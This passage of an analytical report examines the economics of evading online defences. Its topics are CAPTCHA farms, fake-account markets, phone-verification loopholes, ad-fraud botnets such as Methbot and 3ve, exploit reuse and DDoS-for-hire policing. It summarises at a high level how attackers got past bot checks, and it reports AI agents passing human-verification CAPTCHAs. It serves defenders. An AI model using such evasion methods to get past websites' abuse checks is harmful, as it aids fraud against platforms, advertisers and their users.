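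About 60 percent of the requests were for Twitter, mostly to open accounts. Another 9,980 were for OpenAI. The researchers class these as offer abuse, which typically means opening many accounts to collect free trials. Other customers wanted to be first in a queue. The farms received about 90 requests in one day for a Brazilian ticket seller as Taylor Swift concerts went on sale, and others for Spanish visa appointments and British driving tests. Some uses were fairly harmless, such as downloading public records from government websites.

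These figures count attempts and may include failures, because the researchers could not see how the websites responded. They also cover only two farms. But customers would probably not keep paying if the tokens never worked. The farms charged $1 to $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs, compared with a common price of $2 in 2010, so evasion cost about the same even after CAPTCHA companies had completely redesigned their product.

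The farms also received requests for tests without a puzzle, including 205 requests on 28 domains for Turnstile, which the web security company Cloudflare markets as an alternative to CAPTCHAs. That is few, but Turnstile was less than a year old at the time, so the low number is only weak evidence that it is harder to evade.

### Solving by machine, again

Motoyama and colleagues warned in 2010 that a technical breakthrough could bring back CAPTCHA-solving software. In 2024, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that their program, built on a freely available image recognition model, could solve all of the image puzzles in Google's widely used reCAPTCHA v2. Earlier programs had solved 68 to 71 percent. The new program had to solve about as many puzzles as a person before Google let it through, and visitors' cookies and browsing history strongly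 affected how Google treated them, so the puzzles themselves evidently did little to keep programs out.

General AI agents can also pass CAPTCHAs without specific training. In July 2025 a user of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser, posted pictures of it ticking Cloudflare's box to confirm it was human. In November 2025 Roundtable, which sells bot detection, tested three agents on reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60 percent of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56 percent and GPT-5 28 percent. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so those figures are probably too low for today's agents.

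This undermines the argument that solving software is a waste of time. A solver built for one puzzle stops working when the puzzle changes, but a general model can often solve the next one too, so a redesign no longer forces the attacker to pay the fixed cost again. The farms may last a while longer because they charge only a tenth of a cent per answer, and an agent that has to examine several screenshots can easily use more than that in computing. Attackers will presumably keep using farms until models become cheaper, even if models can already solve the puzzles.

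Many agents now shop or book travel for real customers, so a test that only humans can pass would also turn those customers away. Some agents, including OpenAI's, therefore sign their requests cryptographically so that sites can recognise them. For other visitors, sites rely more on the history of the device and internet address, and on asking for something harder to get than a puzzle answer, such as a phone number.

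### Four cents for a Twitter account

A CAPTCHA is usually one of several checks, and merchants make money by passing all of them and selling the finished accounts. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) obtained 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account, and merchants filled 90 percent of orders within three days.

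Twitter's checks raised the price of fake accounts. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without, even though a Hotmail account could cost less than half a cent. Twitter also limited how many accounts anyone could open from one internet address, so the merchants spread their registrations over many addresses, probably those of hijacked computers. One merchant had about 22,000 addresses available on a single day. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, 92 percent of the merchants' attempts failed, a much higher failure rate than was usual for hired workers or even software. The researchers could not explain why, but a failed attempt cost so little that the merchants just made more of them.

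Merchants could also build up large stocks, because Twitter mostly caught accounts when they began to send spam. Half of the accounts were more than 31 days old when sold, and one merchant's were typically almost a year old. Twitter caught only 8 percent of the accounts that stayed unused.

The researchers then looked for traces of the merchants' software, such as patterns in the names it generated and how fast it filled in the form. They found several million matching accounts from the previous year, and Twitter suspended them. They estimated that this removed 95 percent of the accounts the 27 merchants had registered, including those customers had already bought.

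The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts from the ten merchants with the largest stocks, and 90 percent were already suspended when they arrived. "All of the stock got suspended," one merchant wrote, and said the same had happened to every other seller. Another stopped selling Twitter accounts for a time. Two weeks later the researchers bought 6,879 accounts, and 54 percent were already suspended.

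List prices hardly changed during this period, so they didn't reflect the suspension's effect on the cost of a working account. Accounts sold for 4 cents each, but 90 percent were dead, so a working one cost 40 cents. Two weeks later it cost about 9 cents, still twice the usual price. These figures are upper limits, because some merchants replaced dead accounts for free when they had working ones.

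The merchants recovered quickly for much the same reason as botnet owners whose networks were shut down. Twitter destroyed accounts that had cost a few cents to make, but the merchants kept their software, their supply of email addresses and their access to other people's computers. The researchers concluded that Twitter would have to make accounts more expensive to register and catch fake ones at sign-up, before anybody could stockpile them. The 27 merchants together earned only $127,000 to $459,000 in a year from Twitter accounts, so a lasting increase in costs could have hurt them badly.

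### Phone numbers for the price of a puzzle

A phone check makes an account much more expensive because the attacker needs a number that can receive a code. In 2012 and 2013, merchants asked about 10 cents for a Facebook account without a verified phone number and 45 cents to $1.50 for an account with one.

Google also used such checks. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) tracked the prices of 14 merchants who sold phone-verified Google accounts for $85 to $500 per thousand. During the study, the cheaper merchants' prices fell by 30 to 40 percent, while prices above $150 stayed the same.

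Using data on 300,000 accounts that Google had disabled for abuse, the researchers traced much of the problem to internet phone services that gave out free numbers. One service required only a solved CAPTCHA. An attacker could use that first number to get several more, then register several Google accounts with each, so one CAPTCHA led to 25 phone-verified accounts. At $1 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs, the phone number for each account cost 0.004 cents, compared with 14 to 42 cents for a SIM card. From October to January, this method accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled.

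In January 2014 Google blocked the phone numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also allowed only one account per number from other known internet phone services and from certain Indian and Indonesian phone companies. The price of a fake account then returned to its old level. In its abstract, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* calls the connection between cheap numbers and the fall in price a correlation, which is fair, since there was only one fall and one recovery. But the timing and the clear mechanism suggest that cheap numbers caused the fall.

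Merchants kept selling accounts. The researchers bought another 2,478 in April, and the carrier behind 80 percent of their earlier purchases now accounted for only 12 percent. Some of the other accounts used numbers from internet phone services that had not appeared in the data before. Google had restored the cost of phone numbers for merchants, which was the purpose of the check, but this required tracking more than a thousand carriers.

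A market has since developed for renting phone numbers, as one did for buying CAPTCHA answers. By 2014, a buyer could pay about 20 cents to receive one code on somebody else's number. That was about 200 times the price of a CAPTCHA answer, partly because a site can limit how many accounts it accepts from one number. Motoyama and colleagues had suggested in 2010 that phone checks might lead criminals to make money from hijacked smartphones, and Trend Micro's *SMS PVA Services' Use of Infected Android Phones Reveals Flaws* describes services that do so.

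### What a black-market price can tell a defender

If many merchants compete and new ones can easily join them, the price of an account should settle near the cost of making one. The price then estimates the tooling cost that a defence imposes on a fairly competent attacker, and the defender can get this estimate without knowing how the attackers work. Google could have learned from the merchants' price lists that something was wrong with its phone check before it knew what the problem was. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues recommend using prices as this kind of early warning.

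The price needs several corrections, however. The Twitter suspension shows why a defender should buy some accounts and count how many work. How long they keep working also matters. Within a month, Google disabled 68 percent of the first 2,217 accounts the researchers bought. At that rate, accounts that sell for 10 cents each cost about 31 cents per account that survives the month. The more expensive merchants tended to sell accounts that lasted longer, so a low price may just mean that the accounts will be disabled sooner.

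A price can also change for reasons unrelated to the defence. The pay for solving CAPTCHAs fell by more than 90 percent between 2007 and 2010 because employers found poorer people to do the work, not because the puzzles got easier. Demand can also push prices up. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in December 2025, tracks the price of phone-verifying fake accounts on more than 500 platforms. In its data, prices for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rose by 12 and 15 percent respectively in countries where a national election was approaching, probably because people who run influence campaigns were buying. From the price alone, WhatsApp might have concluded that its checks had improved.

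Some CAPTCHA-solving prices are high because customers can't easily switch services. One program for opening accounts in bulk was tied to a solving service that charged over $20 per thousand and shared its income with the program's maker. An independent programmer then wrote an add-on that let users buy solutions from DeCaptcher for $2 per thousand instead. A defender who had looked up only the first price would have overestimated the cost of evasion tenfold.

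Account prices lag behind registration costs when merchants hold stock. If they hold a month's supply, today's price depends partly on what registration cost a month ago. Sometimes no price can be observed. After Google began to demand phone checks from suspicious users, Gmail accounts went from about $8 per thousand to being hard to find at all, according to Motoyama and colleagues. Price data would therefore be missing for the period when the defence was working best.

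The same reasoning applies to identity document checks. Commsrisk reports that dishonest resellers charge scammers far more for a verified internet phone account than the scammers would pay to sign up under their own names. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists shops that claim to sell verified accounts at the payment company Stripe. Such a listing proves little by itself, because some sellers are surely cheating their customers. Several of the Twitter merchants did this by reselling accounts that the researchers had already bought.

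### Whom a cheap barrier keeps out

By 2010 anyone could pay to get past a CAPTCHA, but Motoyama and colleagues argue that the test was still useful. It works roughly like a charge of a tenth of a cent per account, which deters attackers for whom an account is worth less than that. Stefan Savage, a co-author, wrote in the comments at Krebs on Security that a CAPTCHA "filters out" criminals with inefficient business models, so the site can reserve expensive checks such as text messages for far fewer cases.

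Their example uses the Storm botnet, whose pharmacy spam earned about $0.00001 per email. At $1 per thousand answers, a CAPTCHA adds $0.001 to the cost of an account, so the account has to send 100 emails to cover that cost. If the provider shuts it down after 50, the spammer has spent $0.001 to earn $0.0005 and would do better to stop. If the provider shuts it down only after 1,000, the account earns $0.01 and the CAPTCHA costs only a tenth of that.

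The same sum works for finished accounts.

| What the spammer buys | Price | Emails needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One CAPTCHA answer (2010) | $0.001 | 100 |
| Hotmail account (2012–13) | $0.004 to $0.03 | 400 to 3,000 |
| Phone-verified Google account (2013–14) | $0.085 to $0.50 | 8,500 to 50,000 |

The numbers are rough. Email from a webmail account gets past filters more often than email from a botnet and so earns more, which lowers all of these thresholds. But the $0.00001 is the shop's revenue, and a spammer on a 50 percent commission would have to send twice as many emails.

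The table also shows that the defences depend on one another. A CAPTCHA achieves nothing if the provider lets each account send email for months, and fast detection achieves little if a replacement account is free. Motoyama and colleagues suggest that a site should switch to a more expensive check around when the attacker would break even. Until then the attacker is losing money anyway, so a phone check would only annoy honest users.

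The attackers who remain may resemble Mr. E's largest customers. He had thousands of customers, but between five and ten of them accounted for three quarters of his traffic. They presumably earned much more than a tenth of a cent from each answer, so doubling the price of a CAPTCHA would not have stopped them. CAPTCHAs have even less effect on ticket resale. A scalper who makes $50 on one concert ticket could buy 12,000 answers at the farms' highest price of 2023, $4 per thousand, and still make a profit.

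## Advertising fraud: fake clicks, seller lists and arrests

Advertising pays for most free websites, but advertisers can't see who is looking at their ads. Fraudsters exploit this by using programs to click on or watch ads, then collecting the website's share of what advertisers pay. One fake click can bring in as much money as thousands of spam emails, so some fraudsters could afford forms of evasion that most spammers couldn't.

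### How a fake click earns money

In search advertising, the advertiser usually pays only when somebody clicks. Search engines show these ads on their own pages and on other companies' sites, called publishers, which get a share of the price. *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) reports that the search engine typically keeps 30 percent and the publisher gets 70. The publisher may pass the ads on to smaller sites and give them part of its share, and those sites can do the same. The search engine often never learns about the last site in the chain. If two middlemen each kept 30 percent of what they received, that site would get 34 cents of the advertiser's dollar.

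Advertisers usually pay for banner and video ads by the thousand views. *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), by Google and the fraud-detection company White Ops, explains that programs auction this ad space in the milliseconds before a page loads, and that the space may pass through several auctions before an advertiser buys it. A fraudster can register as a publisher or sell visitors to an existing publisher, and the money then looks like ordinary advertising income.

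Advertisers paid 10 to 30 cents for each click that Pearce and colleagues studied, even after a discount for poor quality. At 10 cents, one click brought in as much money as about 12,700 of the Storm botnet's pharmacy emails. A fake click earns money as soon as the ad network accepts it, while a spammer must first find a customer who wants the goods and enters a card number.

Middlemen earn their share whether a click is real or fake. Pearce and colleagues suspect that many publishers knowingly take part in the fraud, and found that middlemen mix bad traffic with good so that the total looks legitimate. A search engine could demand to know where all the traffic comes from, but it would depend on the same middlemen to enforce the rule.

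Some businesses gain more than others from ignoring fake clicks. A search engine that charges for worthless clicks can lose advertisers, and a well-known publisher risks its reputation and its contract. An obscure site has little reputation to lose and may be able to rejoin the ad network through another middleman, so its loss on detection (L) can be close to zero.

### ZeroAccess and the white flag

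In 2010, the operators of the ZeroAccess botnet used it to scare people into paying for fake antivirus software. In 2011 they switched to faking clicks on ads and mining Bitcoin, just before a police operation shut down most of the fake antivirus trade. By August 2013 ZeroAccess had infected an estimated 1.9 million computers, and Microsoft (2013) found more than 800,000 of them active on any given day.

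The simpler of its two clicking programs opened a hidden browser window, visited a site from the operators' list and clicked on an ad. The other, which the researchers named Serpent, waited until the computer's owner searched and clicked on a result, then opened a related ad instead. The advertiser got a real visitor who was interested in the subject and might buy something.

This could have helped the operators because search engines pay less for visitors who rarely buy. Suppose a site sends an advertiser 100 real visitors, of whom 10 buy, and then adds 100 fake clicks. The share of clicks that lead to a purchase falls from 10 to 5 percent, so the search engine halves what it pays per click, and the site earns no more than before. Fake clicks would earn nothing if the discount always worked this well.

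Pearce and colleagues identified 54 sellers whose traffic came mainly from ZeroAccess. Their visitors bought much less often than other sellers' visitors, in some cases only a third as often, so the discount did apply. But the discounted price was still at least 10 cents, which left plenty of profit for a botnet that clicked automatically. Serpent may still have been worth building, because ad networks find it extremely hard to recognise a real person's click as fraud.

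The researchers estimate that ZeroAccess cost advertisers about $100,000 a day. They were confident that the 54 sellers supplied more than 100,000 clicks a day. They doubled this to allow for suspicious sellers they could not confirm, then multiplied it by five because only 367 of the 1,766 clicks they traced had passed through the ad network they were studying. This gave a million clicks a day, at 10 cents each. They call the estimate a best guess, perhaps accurate to within a factor of ten. The security company Sophos had estimated up to $2.7 million a month, or about $90,000 a day. It is also unclear how much the operators received after the middlemen took their shares.

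On December 5, 2013, Microsoft and Europol disabled the servers that directed the clicking. But the infected computers could also pass software to one another without a central server, and the operators used this to send new instructions. Krebs on Security (2013) reports that the fraud resumed overnight and stopped again by morning. German police had quickly tracked down the new servers, according to Microsoft's *ZeroAccess criminals wave white flag*. The operators then distributed an update containing the words "WHITE FLAG", which Microsoft took as a surrender.

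But the operators kept control of the botnet. In March 2014 they restarted it without the search hijacking and ran it until at least July. Dell SecureWorks' *ZeroAccess botnet resumes click fraud activity after six month break* reports that it started again in January 2015, with 55,208 internet addresses taking part over nine days. The operators had made no measurable attempt to infect new computers since the shutdown.

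The operators had already paid the fixed cost (F), so even a small income from the remaining computers was worth collecting. Rebuilding the botnet would have required new spending while Microsoft and several police forces were watching. The shutdown seems to have stopped the operators from investing further, although the fraud continued.

The shutdown also provided rare evidence about who was selling the fake clicks. Researchers could look for traffic that stopped when the servers did and recovered when the operators sent out new instructions. Traffic from honest sellers can also stop suddenly, for instance when an advertiser's budget runs out, so the researchers still had to examine about 2,000 suspicious sellers by hand to find the 54. Without the shutdown, they could not have done the analysis. The chance of detection (q) for an ordinary seller of fake clicks must therefore have been very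 low.

### Methbot's expensive disguise

Hijacked computers are cheap, but antivirus companies keep finding and cleaning them. Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian who called himself the "king of fraud", rented computers instead. According to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, he ran a supposed advertising network with more than 2,000 servers in Dallas and Amsterdam between September 2014 and December 2016. White Ops, which exposed the operation, called it Methbot.

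Ad networks distrust visitors from data centres because people normally browse from homes and offices. Zhukov therefore leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them under the names of large American internet providers. His programmers wrote a browser that simulated mouse movements, stopped videos halfway through, appeared to be logged in to Facebook and could get past CAPTCHAs. His servers loaded real ads on blank pages, which he passed off as the sites of more than 6,000 publishers, including *The New York Times*.

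Krebs on Security (2016) reported that White Ops estimated Methbot's running costs at more than $200,000 a month and the market value of its IP addresses at about $4 million. Zhukov paid a higher tooling cost for a longer bypass lifetime (N), since no antivirus program could remove his servers.

It is less clear how much he earned. Prosecutors later put the total at just over $7 million for more than two years. White Ops had estimated $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day, and Arbel (2016), in *Russian cybergang scored millions in fake-ad scam*, reported that the total could be hundreds of millions. At White Ops' lowest rate, Methbot would have taken $7 million in three days.

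White Ops had multiplied the number of video views Methbot could offer by an average price of $13 per thousand. Not every view offered is sold, and an ad network may refuse to pay for some that are. The $7 million is best treated as a minimum, because prosecutors may have counted only the payments they could prove. But two months at White Ops' lowest estimated rate of income would come to about $158 million, and it is hard to believe that investigators with access to the bank records missed more than 95 percent of the money.

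White Ops' cost estimate also looks high. Zhukov pocketed more than $4.8 million. If that was after expenses, about $2.2 million remained for everything else, enough for only eleven months at $200,000 a month. He may have spent that much only towards the end.

### 3ve, and why its investigators waited

Google and White Ops discovered another operation, 3ve, while assessing Methbot. At first it looked like an ordinary small botnet. In 2017 it grew to offer at least 3 billion ad spaces a day through more than 60,000 seller accounts. Sergey Ovsyannikov, who led part of 3ve, had also helped Methbot's operators disguise their bots, according to *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York).

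3ve combined several methods, so its operators could keep earning when a defender blocked one. Some of its bots ran on servers but used internet addresses that the operators had taken from companies by tampering with the internet's routing system. Ovsyannikov's part used a botnet with up to 700,000 infected computers active at once. Other bots ran entirely through data centres, which made them easier to detect but gave them more bandwidth.

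The operators put a lot of effort into avoiding detection. They checked whether security companies had flagged an infected computer and wrote software that stayed inactive on machines that looked like a researcher's. They changed their code after each surge in activity.

Google and White Ops expected ordinary blocking to interrupt 3ve only briefly, because its operators could quickly get new addresses. They also write that the "prospect of purely financial losses" had not stopped fraudsters from starting new operations. They therefore spent months studying 3ve with other companies, taking care not to alert its operators. The delay presumably cost some advertisers money, although the two companies were protecting their own customers in the meantime.

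Police in Malaysia arrested Ovsyannikov in October 2018. The following month, police arrested Zhukov in Bulgaria and Ovsyannikov's employee Yevgeniy Timchenko in Estonia. The FBI took control of 31 internet domains and searched 89 servers, and the ad space 3ve offered fell almost to zero within 18 hours. The same U.S. Attorney's Office announced charges against eight men in *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*. Five of the men were still at large.

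Ovsyannikov and Timchenko pleaded guilty in September 2019, and Ovsyannikov agreed to give up Swiss bank accounts containing more than $8 million. In November 2021, the court sentenced Zhukov to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million. L was very large for these men, but the five who avoided arrest may have lost little more than the business.

The court cases also allow a rough comparison with spam.

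| Operation | Takings per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Storm's pharmacy spam, 2008 | Up to $7,000 | Extrapolated from 28 attempted purchases |
| ZeroAccess, 2013 | About $100,000 | Extrapolated from 54 traffic sellers |
| Methbot, 2014–16 | About $8,500 | More than $7 million in court, averaged |
| Ovsyannikov's part of 3ve, 2015–18 | About $28,000 | More than $29 million in court, averaged |

These are the amounts that shoppers or advertisers paid, and the criminals received less. The averages also don't show growth, and Methbot probably earned much more at the end than at the beginning. Still, advertising fraud seems to have paid several times as much as a large spam operation, rather than the hundreds of times as much that the first reports on Methbot implied.

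### Checking who may sell an ad

Methbot and 3ve both impersonated well-known publishers because advertisers pay more to appear on those publishers' sites. In 2017 the *Financial Times* found ad exchanges offering space on its website that it had never put up for sale, and estimated the value at £1 million a month. The same year, the IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, introduced ads.txt, a public list of authorised sellers.

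A publisher puts a text file on its website that names the companies and accounts allowed to sell its ad space. When someone offers space on that site, the advertiser's software checks the list and does not bid if the seller is missing. Making the list costs a publisher very little, and a fraudster cannot change it without breaking into the publisher's site.

By November 2018, more than 500,000 domains had a list of authorised sellers. Google and White Ops calculated that 80.3 percent of the ad space 3ve offered in early 2018 came from unauthorised sellers. If every buyer had checked the lists, that space would have earned nothing, however well the bots imitated people, because buyers would have rejected the sellers before considering the viewers.

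But the lists only work if buyers check them. 3ve's operators kept earning money until October 2018, so presumably some buyers didn't check. And almost 20 percent of 3ve's offers came from authorised sellers, more than half of them resellers. Some publishers authorise hundreds of resellers and rarely remove old ones. In 2020 Integral Ad Science, another company that sells fraud detection, described a scheme it called 404bot, in which fraudsters invented pages on real publishers' sites and sold the ad space through companies on long, neglected lists. Integral Ad Science estimated that the scheme cost advertisers at least $15 million.

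An ads.txt file also cannot show whether real people see the ads. A fraudster who owns a website can authorise himself to sell its ad space and then send bots there. This probably earns less per view than impersonating a famous newspaper, so ads.txt files should reduce the payoff from fraud even when they do not prevent it.

Fraudsters were also shifting to fake mobile traffic. Part of 3ve first imitated desktop browsers but increasingly passed its bots off as Android phones, some of which appeared to be using apps. The IAB Tech Lab did not release a version of its list for apps until 2019. Fraudsters may have switched to apps partly because the lists did not yet cover them, but advertisers were also spending more on mobile ads, which gave fraudsters a good reason to switch anyway.

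### BADBOX 2.0 and fraud in the living room

Zhukov spent a great deal making servers look like home computers. The operators of BADBOX 2.0 did not need to, because they used devices already in people's homes. In March 2025 HUMAN (formerly White Ops) reported that the operators had infected more than a million cheap Android devices, including television boxes, tablets and projectors. Some came with malware installed, while others picked it up from unofficial app stores.

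The operators make money by having the infected devices load ads that nobody sees. They also sell access to the devices' internet connections, which other criminals use for things like opening fake accounts. Most people would not think of running an antivirus program on a television box.

HUMAN exposed the original BADBOX in 2023, and in December 2024 German authorities cut off about 30,000 infected devices from the servers that controlled them. The much larger successor appeared within months. The FBI warned the public about it in June 2025, and in July Google sued 25 unnamed people it believed were in China. Google put the number of infected devices at more than 10 million, ten times HUMAN's figure from March. Some of that difference may be growth, but the two companies may also have counted differently. The lawsuit could help Google get domains and servers shut down, but a civil case cannot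 put anyone in prison, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

Other fraudsters put their software in phone apps. In September 2025 HUMAN described SlopAds, a group of 224 Android apps with 38 million downloads, which offered 2.3 billion ad spaces a day at its peak. The apps loaded hidden ads only for users who had arrived through the operators' own advertising, so a researcher who downloaded one directly from Google's app store would see nothing wrong. The operators gave up income from some users, and paid to attract others, to stay undetected for longer. Google removed the apps.

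In January 2026 the security company Synthient reported that a botnet called Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices, many of them unofficial Android television boxes. Its operators sold access to the devices' internet connections, which customers could use for advertising fraud, among other things.

### Who produces the loss figures

Estimates of total advertising fraud vary even more than estimates for single operations. Pearce and colleagues cite up to 10 percent of all clicks and hundreds of millions of dollars a year. By 2016 *AdWeek* was reporting $7 billion a year, and *Fortune* (2016) mentioned advertisers who put the share of bots as high as a third. For 2019, the Association of National Advertisers and White Ops estimated worldwide losses of $5.8 billion, while the market research company Juniper Research estimated $42 billion.

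The 2019 estimates differ partly because the lower one covered only bots, while Juniper's included other kinds of fraud. Both companies also benefited if the problem looked large, because White Ops sold fraud detection and Juniper sold reports about the market. Ad networks have better data but benefit if the problem looks small. The network that helped Pearce and colleagues considered its click data so sensitive that they could publish some of it only in relative terms.

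Whether a fraudster will invest in evasion depends on what one operation can earn after the middlemen take their share, so none of these totals is much use for predicting it. The payments prosecutors documented for Methbot and 3ve are a better starting point, although they are minimums and come only from operations that investigators caught.

### Paying for evasion month after month

Storm's pharmacy spam would have brought in at most about $210,000 a month, barely enough to cover White Ops' estimate of Methbot's running costs, before the spammers paid themselves or the affiliate program. Spammers could get around filters cheaply, but Methbot and 3ve needed programmers and a constant supply of new internet addresses, and their operators kept paying for both. Ovsyannikov's operation lasted almost three years, even though two well-equipped companies worked against it for much of that time.

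Higher payoffs explain part of this, but so does the fact that many of the companies best placed to notice the fraud lost nothing by it. Banks that served spammers' pharmacies risked fines from Visa, while a middleman who passed on fake views usually kept the commission. In 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that when Google refunded advertisers for some fake traffic, it returned only its own fee, typically 7 to 10 percent of the price, because the rest had already gone to other companies.

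Advertisers lost money, but they could not always tell. A shop that pays for search clicks can count how many lead to a sale, and search engines use such counts to calculate their discount for poor traffic. Methbot mainly targeted video ads, which companies often use to make a brand familiar. These companies do not expect viewers to buy anything straight away, so the lack of sales from bot viewers did not make them suspicious.

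## Which conditions made these attackers adapt or quit

Spammers, account sellers and advertising fraudsters got past most of the defences they met, but a few defences forced some of them to close or move elsewhere. The table lists the best-documented cases. Its figures come from different years, and some show a shop's sales while others show the amount the criminals took.

| Defence | Payoff | Tooling cost | What the attacker lost | Time to replace it | Alternatives | Outcome |
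|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | About $8 in sales per million emails | Software that varies the wording, written once | Unread emails, blacklisted computers worth cents | Minutes | Recipients with weaker filters | Spammers evaded and sent more |
| Hosting shutdowns | Up to $7,000 in sales a day for a large botnet | New control servers, sometimes a new botnet | Days to months of trade | Two days to four months | Other hosting companies | Spam recovered |
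| Payment blocking | A shop's whole card income | New bank account, screening of customers | Money the bank held back, sometimes over $1 million | Five days to several weeks | Few, as other payment methods mostly failed | Most pharmacies changed banks, some software sellers quit |
| CAPTCHAs | A fraction of a cent per spam account, $50 per concert ticket | $1 to $4 per thousand answers | A tenth of a cent | Seconds | Sites without the test | Attackers paid for answers, except presumably the poorest |
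| Phone checks | 8.5 to 50 cents per Google account sold | 14 to 42 cents per SIM card, almost nothing while free numbers lasted | An account and its number | Under three months | Other phone companies | Merchants kept selling, at the old higher price |
| Seller lists | The extra price of space on a famous site | A website of one's own, or a careless reseller | The sale | Unknown | Buyers who did not check, phone apps | Some fraudsters probably moved |
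| Arrests | $7 million to $29 million over two to three years | Perhaps $200,000 a month | Liberty and millions in savings | Never, for those in prison | Countries that do not extradite | These operations ended, others started |

### A larger payoff buys more evasion

Payoff predicts how much attackers will spend on evasion better than it predicts whether they will try it. The owners of the Storm botnet earned almost nothing per email but still got past filters, because evasion cost them even less. Methbot's owner took in millions and spent heavily on disguising his operation.

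Payment blocking is the most useful row here because similar sellers responded to it differently. Most pharmacies stayed in business, while several software sellers closed. Pharmacies earned more, and brand owners pursued the pharmacies' new accounts less thoroughly, but the records cannot show which of these differences kept them in business.

### Why attackers reuse old tools

An attacker who builds a tool risks more than one who pays by the use. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, calculated what this means for criminals who break into computers in bulk. To use a flaw in a program, these criminals need an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Writing an exploit is expensive and running it costs very little, but it works on fewer computers each month as owners install repairs. The attacker does best to keep using the old exploit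 until its income has dropped far enough to justify writing another. In the model, the best time to wait is

**T = (1/δ) · ln( C/r − G · δ/(λ + δ) )**

- C: the cost of writing the new exploit
- r: the income from one infected computer
- G: the number of computers that the new exploit would reach and the old one would not
- λ: the rate at which owners repair their computers
- δ: the rate at which the attacker discounts future income

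C/r is the number of computers the attacker must infect to pay for the new exploit. The attacker waits longer when that number is higher, and less long when the new exploit gives access to many additional computers. If C is close to zero, the attacker has no reason to wait.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on attack records they collected in 2013 from the antivirus company Symantec. The records covered more than a million computers for up to three years. For pairs of attacks on similar computers, they checked whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first, and it usually did. A second attack became more likely to use a different flaw only after about 800 days, and about a fifth of attacks 1,000 days apart still relied on the same exploit.

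Attackers also rarely used two flaws in the same version of a program, since a second exploit would reach no new computers. The clearest exception was Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was a rearranged copy of the first with different variable names. This exception supports the model because the copy took almost no effort to write. The results for server software were less clear, and the model explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how many computers attackers hit.

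Attackers might also reuse old exploits because very few people can write new ones. Allodi and colleagues doubt this because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they could not observe the exploit writers directly. The model also assumes that keeping an exploit running takes almost no effort. If defenders made upkeep harder, attackers might still avoid work, but when they switched to new exploits would change.

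Attackers who rent evasion pay almost none of C themselves, as with the buyers of CAPTCHA answers. The service still has to adapt when the defence changes, but it can spread that cost over thousands of customers. A defender should therefore find out whether anybody sells evasion before asking how hard it is to build.

### Most software flaws go unused

Recent figures also suggest that attackers are selective. In November 2026, the number of software flaws published that year passed 100,000, about twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck put the share exploited at about 1.4 percent (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Among flaws found with the help of AI, VulnCheck (2026) confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061, or 1.3 percent.

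The other 98 percent of flaws may have no recorded attacks for reasons other than laziness. Many give an attacker little control or are in programs that few people use, so exploiting them would not be worthwhile even if it were easy. Some attacks also go unnoticed.

The percentage is an even worse guide to change over time. The website Zero Day Clock counts published and exploited flaws separately, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the total without giving attackers anything new. If the share stayed at 1.4 percent while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws would double too, but other counts show slower growth. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 percent while publications rose by 105 percent. The Next Web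 reports about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in the two previous years.

The number of exploited flaws grew faster in Google's count. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Even so, attackers have not started exploiting new flaws as fast as researchers have published them.

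These attackers do act quickly on the flaws they want. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that most exploitation now begins within days. The 800-day wait in Symantec's records is much longer, partly because those records covered all attacks, most of which reused something old, while the 71 percent covers only flaws that somebody exploited.

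Attackers acted quickly but selectively in November 2026, when more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records program, became public. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy copies of the program that VulnCheck put online. Attackers began using five flaws within 24 hours, but over 23 days they used only six of the new flaws, along with two older ones. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to work out exploits from published repairs. That would lower C, which the model predicts would shorten waits.

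### Police action against DDoS-for-hire services

None of the seven defences shows clearly how attackers respond to the fear of punishment. Prosecutors charged eight men over Methbot and 3ve, but nobody measured what other fraudsters did next. DDoS-for-hire services provide better evidence. They sell attacks that overload a target, such as a website or a rival gamer's home connection, usually for $10 to $20 a month. Police believe most of the customers are minors. Because police have acted against these services repeatedly, researchers can treat each action as a natural experiment and compare the number of attacks before and after it.

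Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used two sources in *Booting the Booters*: a network of decoy computers that attackers mistook for machines they could use to amplify their traffic, and the running attack totals that many services publish to impress customers. The researchers fitted a trend and a seasonal pattern to the decoys' weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the fitted level. They found five, and each began around the time of a widely reported event.

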